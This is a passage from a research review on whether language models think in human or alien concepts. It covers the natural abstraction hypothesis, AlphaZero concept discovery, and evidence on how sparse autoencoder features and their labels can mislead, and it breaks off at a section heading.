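The thought experiment shows that good predictions and fluent conversation don't prove that a mind shares our concepts. It is less useful as a description of language models. Its defenders in the thread accept that a full quantum simulation would take far too much computation to be feasible, and a residual stream of some tens of thousands of numbers could not hold the quantum fields of even one person. A model that small has to summarise, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about which summaries it will find. Training on huge amounts of English also favours internal terms that translate easily into English. If a language model did work like the quantum simulator, we would have no reason to expect it to represent the Golden Gate Bridge with a single direction.

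An AI with totally foreign concepts would also lack some of the abilities that make an AI dangerous. One commenter points out that a mind with no concepts in common with ours could not read our science books. It would have to work out physics for itself through physical experiments, which take time, and it would be bad at manipulating people. An AI that can learn science from our books probably has enough in common with us to learn what we want too. The quantum simulator escapes this objection only because, in the example, it starts with complete physics.

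A milder version of the argument is harder to dismiss. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes an AI that understands our concepts accurately, sees that they are wrong, and thinks in better ones. The commenter compares it to an adult listening to a four-year-old explain that the government does bad things because there are evil people in it, and that the solution is to replace them with good people. The adult can follow this theory and predict what the child will say next, but wouldn't use it to understand the government. An SAE trained on such an AI while it read human text would find many human concepts, because the AI would be using them to model the people who wrote the text.

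The distinction may matter little for a model trained only to predict text, since most of its job is to model authors. It matters more once developers also reward the model for succeeding at tasks, because the best way to complete a task may not be the way a human author would describe it.

### Olah's curve

Olah has suggested that models become more readable and then less readable as they get stronger. Unlike the previous two arguments, this predicts how the use of foreign concepts should depend on a model's strength. Evan Hubinger described the suggestion in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah, who called the post a pretty accurate description of his views.

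The curve plots how interpretable a model is against how strong it is. It starts with simple, interpretable models such as linear regression, whose coefficients anyone can read off. Interpretability then drops before rising again. Olah's evidence for the rise was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has clearer concepts than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He expected the rise to continue until around human-level performance. After that, in Hubinger's words, models move to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts", a stretch labelled "increasingly alien abstractions" on the graph.

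"Alien" has a weaker meaning here than in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. In the comments on Hubinger's post, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would sit on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate wildly, but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack and hoped people could understand them with effort. He expects the downward slope to consist of very useful abstractions that "take more and more effort to understand". The slope would then start with foreign concepts that people can learn, which leaves open whether it ever reaches untranslatable ones. Hubinger suspects that the decline comes from relying on unaided humans, and that with AI assistance, readability might level off or keep rising.

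The evidence for the curve was thin. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, pointed out that the concepts in image classifiers only appear close to human ones, since researchers mostly didn't know how the networks construct them. If you search widely enough for the image that most activates a given neuron, you get something bizarre and unrecognizable, which suggests that the neuron's familiar label was incomplete.

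A proper test would take a series of models in one domain, from well below human level to well above it, and measure their readability in the same way. If the curve is right, readability should peak near human level. Beyond that level, the features that are hardest to explain should matter a great deal to performance, and experts should need longer and longer to learn them. If readability stayed flat or kept rising far past human level, as the strong natural abstraction hypothesis predicts, the final part of the curve would be wrong. If readability fell well before models reached human level, the middle part would be wrong.

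This test is hard to run with SAEs. The score depends on the size of the dictionary and on the language model that writes the descriptions, so both would have to stay fixed. The test would also be much clearer for a board game, because language models don't pass human level at a single point. They are far better than people at some things and still worse at others.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar decline within a single model. They studied an 18-layer transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level and trained probes to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, their best method was right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65%. They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

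That conclusion goes beyond the results. Near the output, the model mainly needs an estimate of how good a move is, and it could discard the familiar concepts it used to reach that estimate. The researchers don't identify any foreign concept that replaces them. Also, the layers of one model are not a series of increasingly strong models.

A more telling result comes from probes they trained on ordinary chess positions and tested on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. For knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares for a knight, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. A strong human player would recognise an outpost in either game. Either the model's version of the concept is partly tied to familiar positions, or the probe was detecting something that usually accompanies an outpost.

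### Chess concepts that no person had

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so the argument from human text gives no reason to expect human concepts in it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. It also split the activations into components without using labels, and several of these components made sense to people. This is better evidence for natural abstractions than any feature of a language model, though AlphaZero and human players share a small world with exact rules.

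It was harder to find out whether AlphaZero also had concepts that people lacked. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game where its 37th move astonished experts, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that people still don't understand the general concept behind the move, if there was one. Go players went on to learn a lot from the moves that superhuman programs recommend. But when Filan reviewed Hubinger's post, he knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had gained by examining the inside of such a program.

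Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this for chess. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations without knowing in advance what they were looking for, and selected those that were both new and teachable. Their method doesn't use an SAE. Lomasov and colleagues describe an adapted version that looks for one direction v in the activations. Given pairs of positions, one with the concept (activation r⁺) and one without it (r⁻), the aim is to make

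v · r⁺ ≥ v · r⁻

hold for as many pairs as possible, while keeping the sum of the absolute values of v's entries small. The direction then ranks positions by how strongly they show the concept, and it uses few coordinates to do so.

Chess players can't learn a concept from a direction in AlphaZero's activations, so Schut and colleagues turned each concept into prototypes, which are puzzles paired with their solutions. They gave these to four grandmasters, each of whom has won a world title in classical, blitz or women's classical chess. All four were better at solving positions that exemplify the concepts after a phase in which they could learn from AlphaZero.

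This is the best demonstration so far that a network can contain useful concepts that even the strongest human experts lack. It is much more direct evidence than an unexplained feature in a language model, which might only need a better label. But Schut and colleagues stress the small scale. With four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from grasping a concept and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

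The experiment also counts against the idea that these concepts are alien in the strict sense, because the grandmasters learned them, apparently from examples alone. It doesn't show that all of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable, since the researchers selected for teachability and an untranslatable concept would never have reached the grandmasters. It therefore establishes that learnable foreign concepts exist, but leaves open how many alien ones there are.

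The AlphaZero study also shows that whether a concept can be learned depends on the learner. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. AlphaZero's concepts were most likely to fall within that zone for world champions. Most people would presumably learn nothing from the same puzzles without years of study.

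It is uncertain how far the evidence from AlphaZero applies to language models. AlphaZero learned without human examples and had a precise measure of success, which let it go beyond human play. A model trained to predict human text has less need for new concepts, at least in areas that people write about well. The comparison is closer for models that also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming.

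### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim call the chess concepts "alien, but learnable", and they think interpretability researchers should expect many more like them. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so their experiments don't test this. They propose giving machine concepts new names to counter researchers' tendency to see the human concepts they were hoping for. People can combine these new words with ordinary language.

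They also answer the objection that the gap will close by itself as models improve. Adding one meaningless word to a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and people still can't explain why. The researchers expect superhuman machines to widen the gap, since by definition we don't yet know how to do what those machines do. The prompt example is evidence that models respond to distinctions people don't draw. The prediction about superhuman machines is close to Olah's view of what happens past human level, and it depends on superhuman performance requiring new concepts, when greater speed or memory might sometimes be enough.

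To show how new words could work, the researchers added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, Google's open language model. A model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers trained only the new word's embedding, so Gemma behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. Each training prompt contained the word and was paired with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training gives the word whatever meaning makes the preferred responses more likely.

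In two of their experiments, the researchers trained a new word to convey a human concept to the model. When they asked Gemma in plain English for a response of several hundred words, it never met the length requirement, but it did so much more often when they replaced "ensure" with a trained word. They trained another word to mean variety and tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma strongly favours 5 and 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after a hundred guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied. Both results show that new words can help people control Gemma, but neither shows that Gemma has a foreign concept.

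In the third experiment, the researchers instead trained a word meant to capture what Gemma itself rates as good. They had Gemma produce several responses to each request and score them, then trained the word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave an effusive, richly worded answer. Asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often the responses it scored lowest. Across 50 samples of each kind, the average score was 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely" good and 3.2 for "extremely not" good.

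The difference is modest, and Gemma did all the scoring. More importantly, what people learned from the word is easy to say in English: Gemma rates effusive answers highly and refusals poorly. The researchers accept that any concept may be describable in ordinary language, even if the description is long and cumbersome. Their case for new words would hold even if people could learn every machine concept, so it gives no reason to think any are alien in the strict sense.

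## The case that the dictionary, not the model, supplies the concepts

On both views so far, the readable features belong to the model, and the disagreement is about what else it contains. On the third view, those features may not belong to the model. A feature also depends on the text that researchers ran through the model, the assumptions built into the SAE, and whoever wrote the label. If these were enough to make features readable, researchers would find familiar features whether the network had human concepts, alien concepts, or no concepts.

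The same doubt applies to features nobody can interpret. They may be by-products of how the SAE divides up activations, in which case they are not evidence of alien concepts either.

Few researchers fully defend this view. Most of the evidence for it comes from people who want better tests of SAEs and accept that trained models may still have real features. They remove something the features are supposed to depend on, such as the model's training, and check whether the usual scores fall.

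### What an SAE assumes

Activations don't come already divided into concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every method of dividing them depends on a prior assumption about what the pieces are like. SAEs are built on the assumption that features are rarely active and add together linearly. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs discard weak activations, so they work well only if a further assumption holds, that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important.

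An invented example shows how these assumptions could produce a familiar concept. Suppose a model uses two internal variables, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are active at strength 1 whenever it reads a French contract, so the activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each variable reconstructs this activation perfectly, with a total feature activity of 2. A dictionary with a single feature along (0.71, 0.71) does the same with a total of only 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours it.

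A researcher would label the single feature "French contracts", and the label would predict its activity very well. But that concept would have come from the text and the sparsity penalty, so the label wouldn't show whether the model's two variables are "French" and "contract" or two things people have no words for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers choose their assumptions either because they expect them to fit the data or because they expect the results to be easier to understand. The second reason makes it harder to tell whether models use human concepts, because a method chosen partly for results that are easy to understand will tend to make models look easy to understand.

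This argument shows only that an SAE could mislead us. Its assumptions may be roughly true of language models, in which case the features could be the model's own. One way to make progress is to test how well SAEs work when their assumptions are exactly right.

### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. They measured success by comparing each true direction with the nearest one in the dictionary, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

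When every true feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

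These results show that good reconstruction does not imply correct features. A dictionary can explain about as much variance as those for Claude 3 Sonnet did and still miss almost everything it was meant to find. If a dictionary is wrong in this way, its unreadable features are not hidden concepts of the model.

It is less clear how often real dictionaries go wrong like this, because the artificial features were independent, whereas real concepts tend to occur together. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With 20 active features, its average similarity to the true directions was 0.64. BatchTopK averaged only 0.32, although it still explained 80% of the variance.

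Even TopK depends on a good guess about how many features should be active at once, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, with 128 true features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when researchers raised the number of active features from 20 to 50.

### Partly random dictionaries

With a real model there is no list of true features to check against. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones, mainly on the middle layers of the small model Gemma-2-2B. If the usual tests detect real features, the handicapped SAEs should do much worse. There were three kinds:

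- In a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and fixed, but the SAE still learns when to activate each one.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.
- In a frozen encoder, fixed random weights determine what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.

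The researchers scored every SAE on several tests. The probing test finds the single feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as a particular language or profession, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test copies selected feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". An edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French. The table gives the average scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12.

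| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, where guessing would again score 0.5, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The researchers conclude that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

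That much is right, but the handicapped SAEs are less random than they sound. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the soft-frozen decoder's 73,728 starting points, and infer that these features can hardly line up with real concepts. But a feature can learn a lot without lining up that closely. If a feature starts in a random direction r, and a concept's direction c is perpendicular to r, the feature can move to 0.8r + 0.6c and stay within the limit. Its similarity to the concept is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

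The frozen-decoder test has a different weakness, which is that the SAE still learns when its features activate, and this is what the labels describe. Only freezing the encoder makes the features' responses random, and only about 30% of the features of the SAE with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

No single handicapped SAE matched the fully trained one on everything. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

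The editing scores are also easy to misread. They average how often an edit changes its target and how often it leaves everything else alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In Llama, one frozen dictionary reconstructed none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527. The trained SAE therefore had little editing success for a random dictionary to match. The same was true in the later Gemma layer, where the scores were similarly close.

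### Changing only the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a dictionary were a list of the model's own concepts, changing only the seed should produce roughly the same list.

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported the result that gives their paper its title, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Korznikov and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that SAEs are highly sensitive to their starting point, and one of their own observations may help explain why. After 5% of its training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved. If an SAE can explain most of the variance with directions close to where they started, there is little reason to expect different seeds to produce the same dictionary.

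Seed dependence means that no single dictionary can be treated as the complete and unique list of a model's concepts, but it doesn't show that the features are unreal. Two dictionaries could contain different samples from a very large set of real concepts, or they could divide the same concepts up differently, much as dictionaries of different sizes do. Both could also contain artefacts. Counting the matching features doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

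A feature that appears with every seed may still not be one of the model's concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence alone doesn't validate a feature's meaning, and a feature that comes from the text may well appear every time.

### Readable features in an untrained network

The most direct way to test whether the text supplies the features is to remove everything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three kinds of random network. The first was the model before training. The second had all its weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was the same, except that it kept the trained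 token embeddings.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features. It then received texts with some tokens highlighted and used each description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. At the largest model size, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained network. At the smallest, the random networks scored lower, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found when they shuffled the weights of a one-layer model.

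A network that has learned nothing can still have readable features because it passes on structure from its input. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature activities and D contains the features' directions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the list z is exactly the same. If the token "papers" always enters the network as the same vector, an SAE can find a feature for "papers" after many random layers. Real layers contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve sparse structure and sometimes increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more in transformers.

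In a control, each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. Scores were close to chance, even though the rest of the network was trained. Readable features therefore appear only when the input represents the same token in the same way each time.

The experiment shows that a high average interpretability score is not evidence that a model has learned the concepts in its features' labels. It does not show that the features of trained models are no different from those of random networks. Heap and colleagues' samples show that random networks tend to produce features that track strings of letters rather than concepts. One feature fires on "Stark" in the names of a city in Mississippi, a lighting company and a comic-book hero. Another fires on "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov.

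To measure the difference, the researchers calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

which is zero for a feature that responds to only one token. In the trained models, the average spread increased in later layers. In the random networks it was generally lower and didn't increase in this way. Spread isn't the same as abstraction, since the unreadable features of the control were also widely spread. But in the largest model, only the trained version had features that were both widely spread and well described.

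Text alone could explain a feature for one token, but not the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to the bridge in several languages and in photographs. This refutes the claim that text alone could explain all the readable features, but it doesn't show how many features are of this kind. Trained models also have many single-token features, which could appear whatever concepts the model uses.

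Text may be unusually easy for SAEs to break into meaningful features. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers trained on chess games, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is already sparse along meaningful lines, because most words and topics are rare, while a useful chess concept like a fork may not be. If so, the data contributes more to the features SAEs find in language models than to those they find in chess models.

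### Poor results on practical tasks

SAE features have also been less useful than many researchers hoped. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or telling which headlines made the front page. They reasoned that if features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on them should have an advantage when examples are few, unbalanced or mislabelled.

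For most comparisons, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new data. They measured whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance did not improve with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers gave no benefit with mislabelled data and often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

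In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe similar results from a test with 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than SAE features, and both prompting and further training were better at steering a model towards them. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and said it would give SAE research a lower priority.

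These are good reasons to use other tools for such tasks, but a feature can be real without being useful for them. An SAE's output contains at most the information in the activation, and usually less. Logistic regression can use the whole activation and learn a suitable direction from labelled examples, so a real feature may be redundant.

In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a classifier used eight features to recognise the phrase "living room" in sentences, and then in translations of them. One feature was labelled "mentions of living rooms", while another supposedly responded to materials for scientific experiments. The classifier performed better when the researchers kept only the most relevant feature. The dictionary contained a suitable feature, but the method had combined it with less relevant ones.

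The tasks also test for the researchers' concepts rather than the model's. If a model's concept of happiness differs from the one used to label a set of tweets, a feature that captured the model's concept perfectly would still misclassify some of the tweets. Poor results are therefore compatible with the model having alien concepts. Good results wouldn't have shown that the features were real either, since partly random dictionaries can also do fairly well at probing.

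### What steering can establish

Defenders of SAE features often point to steering. Turning up the code error feature can make a model invent an error message, which they argue shouldn't happen if the feature merely reflected patterns in the text. The choice of direction also matters. When He and colleagues added a random feature to Qwen3-4B, it didn't increase refusals the way their refusal feature did.

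The editing results of Korznikov and colleagues don't refute this. Their test involves learning which of a dictionary's many features to copy, and a large enough set of random directions can approximate almost any change to an activation. This approximation less easily explains why a single feature, labelled in advance, has the effect expected from its label.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which steering can still mislead. In a simplified version, an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but is normally zero. An input with the concept gives (1, 0), and one without it gives (0, 0). The direction (0.71, 0.71) correlates with the concept, so a researcher might label it with that concept. Copying the first input's component along this direction into the second input's activation gives (0.5, 0.5).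 The second coordinate is now active, so the output changes as a researcher would expect from the label, but through a route the model didn't use before the intervention.

The reply from steering therefore partly succeeds, because steering shows that some directions are connected to the model's behaviour in a way that fits their labels, and no fact about the text alone could explain that. But it doesn't show that the model itself uses those directions as units. If removing a direction leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, that result is also inconclusive, because the model may represent the same thing elsewhere.

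### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues reply to the negative results by distinguishing two kinds of task. In classification and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and wants to act on it, and there are many good ways to do that without an SAE. In other tasks, the researcher is trying to find the concept, such as what makes people click on headlines, and has no list of candidates. They argue that SAEs are especially useful for these tasks because an SAE provides a large but manageable set of precise concepts to search.

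In a supporting experiment, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected the features that best predicted an outcome such as engagement with headlines, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and human raters found them more helpful.

The argument convincingly defends the usefulness of SAEs, although Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will also become competitive on known concepts. It is much weaker evidence that features are real. Once the method has suggested that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can label the headlines directly and ignore the SAE. Peng and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets researchers catch an unreliable feature later. It also means the method could succeed with features that play no role in the model.

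Another of their examples is more relevant because it concerns the model's own computation and involves a concept the researchers hadn't specified in advance. A language model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Researchers using a close relative of an SAE found a "rabbit" feature that was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed it.

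But Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer, so even a familiar concept, such as their example "surprise," can count. Their method reports each discovery as a short description in ordinary language. If a model did have a concept that nobody could put into words, this search would either miss it or name it after the nearest familiar concept.

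## How well human descriptions fit the features

Even a feature that belongs to the model can have the wrong label, so the case that language models think mostly in human concepts depends on labels being accurate as well as familiar. Results on their accuracy vary widely. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard automated test on a widely used dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, and its descriptions scored 0.84 out of 1. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced all the features for one part of a small model with activity predicted from their descriptions. The model then did about as badly as if they had deleted that part.

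Both results can be right because the tests use different standards for a good description. Leo Gao's standard is among the strictest. He calls a feature explainable only if people could follow a procedure that predicts activity whenever the feature is active and never when it is inactive. He thinks that, by this standard, the features of even the best SAEs generally have no simple explanation.

### A label that is too broad

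Gao's example is a neuron in GPT-2 that appeared to activate on the word "stop". Most occurrences of "stop" did not activate it, and it was instead responding to the word in phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". That pattern is still simple, but Gao finds it plausible that many features have no simple, accurate description. He expects the problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

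The wrong label could pass testing, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a feature behaves like this neuron, and researchers check it on a million tokens of text, split into 20,000 passages of 50 tokens. Suppose also that no passage contains more than one "stop" or more than one token on which the feature is active.

| Token | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 57 | 443 | 500 |
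| Anything else | 3 | 999,497 | 999,500 |

The label "stop" has a specificity of 57/60 (95%), because the word is nearly always there when the feature is active, but its sensitivity is only 57/500 (about 11%). Suppose that "stop" follows "don't" or "won't" 61 times, and the feature is active on 55 of these. A label that includes this context has a specificity of 55/60 (92%) and a sensitivity of 55/61 (90%), so it is much better overall. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues call specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision", because they treat the label as a prediction of the feature.

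A scoring method would catch the mistake only if it included some of the 443 cases in which "stop" appears and the feature is inactive. In simulation, the method behind Cunningham and colleagues' scores, a language model uses the description to predict the feature's strength on every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers have traditionally done this only on passages where the feature is active. The label "stop" would score well on this feature's 60 active passages, because it picks out exactly the right word in 57 of them.

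Paulo and colleagues developed several alternatives to simulation that are at least five times cheaper and include text that doesn't activate the feature. In detection, a language model reads whole passages and uses the description to judge which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, the language model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so the researchers recommend using more than one method.

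Detection could still miss the mistake. Suppose the researchers use the 60 active passages and 60 inactive ones chosen at random. Only about 2% of inactive passages contain "stop", so the sample would probably include just one. A language model that follows the label would classify about 116 of the 120 passages correctly, or 97%. If the researchers instead chose 60 inactive passages that all contain "stop", the model would get all 60 wrong, and its accuracy for the same feature and label would fall to 57/120, or 48%.

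Passages that match the label in this way but don't activate the feature are called hard negatives. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it predicts activity on unseen text. For stronger support, they require hard negatives, counterexamples, and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

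Short labels often fail this last requirement. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with another feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

These numbers make the problem look worse than it is. The features come from many layers, and a model could reasonably represent plural nouns in more than one of them. Many of the labels also concern singular and plural forms, so some overlap is unsurprising. The experts' notes also show that the features are not all copies. Some of the "plural nouns" features respond in algebra, for example, and others in scientific writing or code. Like Bricken and colleagues' many features for "the", these are narrower than the familiar concept. McCann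 proposes scoring a description by whether it separates text that activates the feature from text that activates its nearest neighbours but not the feature itself, but has not yet applied this score to a dictionary.

### Weak activations and mixed features

Gao also warns that features often have extremely good top examples and terrible weaker ones, so the top examples give a misleading picture of the rest. His team's online viewer shows random activations first for this reason.

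Paulo and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples affects a feature's description. For more than 500 features, they scored each description on text from every tenth of the feature's range of activity and on text where the feature was inactive. Descriptions based only on the examples that activated the feature most strongly were concise and good at ruling out text where it was inactive, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range caught more of these, but some became too broad to be informative.

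Two descriptions from their randomly chosen examples differ in quality. One, "third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", scored 0.95 for detection. Another, which began "proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68, where guessing would score about 0.5. The second description uses only familiar words, but it barely narrows down what the feature responds to.

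A feature may represent one familiar concept even if its weak activations don't fit its description well. Some of these activations may be interference from other features in superposition, while others may show that the feature is a mixture of concepts. Gao and colleagues report that a large fraction of the random activations in their dictionaries, especially for GPT-4, are not yet adequately monosemantic. They think better methods and larger dictionaries might solve this.

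Automated tests can also miss mixtures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text may not mention either. The label "Socrates" would then get a perfect score, because predicting that the feature is inactive would always be correct.

Zhang and Wang argue that SAE features should work as "atomic interpretable units", which requires each feature to represent one concept and each concept to have one feature. To test the first requirement, they show a language model three passages on which a feature has low, medium and high activity. The model must rank the passages by the feature's activity, using only the feature's description. Random guessing would give the right order one time in six.

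This test covered more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. The features were grouped by dominance, meaning a feature's average share of the total activity on an input. The language model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The features that account for most of a dictionary's activity are therefore slightly harder to describe.

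The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE designs did not show it. The overall error rate is more informative, since the order was wrong more than a third of the time even for the less dominant features. The descriptions therefore capture much of what determines a feature's strength but also miss much of it.

Zhang and Wang interpret the lower scores of dominant features as hidden polysemanticity, but a description can fail this test even if the feature represents only one concept. A feature for legal disputes might respond more strongly to some disputes than others for reasons the label leaves out. Their better evidence comes from 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, where the scoring didn't use a language model. The dominant features in these SAEs were also less likely to respond to only one concept.

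### New text that fits the description

Another way to measure sensitivity is to write new text that should activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's score is the fraction of new passages that activate it. They left the automated descriptions out of the prompt, since in early trials these had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They suspect the descriptions were sometimes too general.

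In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, researchers found 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on an automated test. Of these, 94% were active on more than half of the new passages. Of the other 82, 23 were active on a fifth or fewer.

These failures could have come from badly written passages, so the researchers showed raters 62 passages that had failed to activate well-described features, mixed with real activating passages and unrelated ones, without telling them which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. In these cases, the feature distinguishes between passages that people can't tell apart, even with examples in front of them.

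The 6% figure probably understates how common this is. The researchers started with 10,000 features but tested only 2,061. They excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and those that often became inactive when the surrounding text was cut to ten tokens on each side. These exclusions make the test fairer but remove rare features and those that depend on long contexts, which are likely to be the hardest to describe. The 1,347 features with high scores are about two thirds of those tested but only 13% of the original sample. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, which is consistent with Gao's concern about increasingly specific features.

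Gao describes another failure, in which a feature's context is clear but the words it is active on within that context follow no clear pattern. For example, a feature may be active only in financial news, but on seemingly random words. The label "financial news" would then have perfect specificity, and it might score well in detection, where the language model doesn't have to identify which words the feature is active on.

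Some features that are hard to describe from the text that activates them may make more sense in terms of what the model is about to write. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description and its detection score was only 0.6. Among the features they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have effects on the output that were slightly easier to describe. A poor score on input text is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no familiar meaning.

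### Replacing every feature with its description

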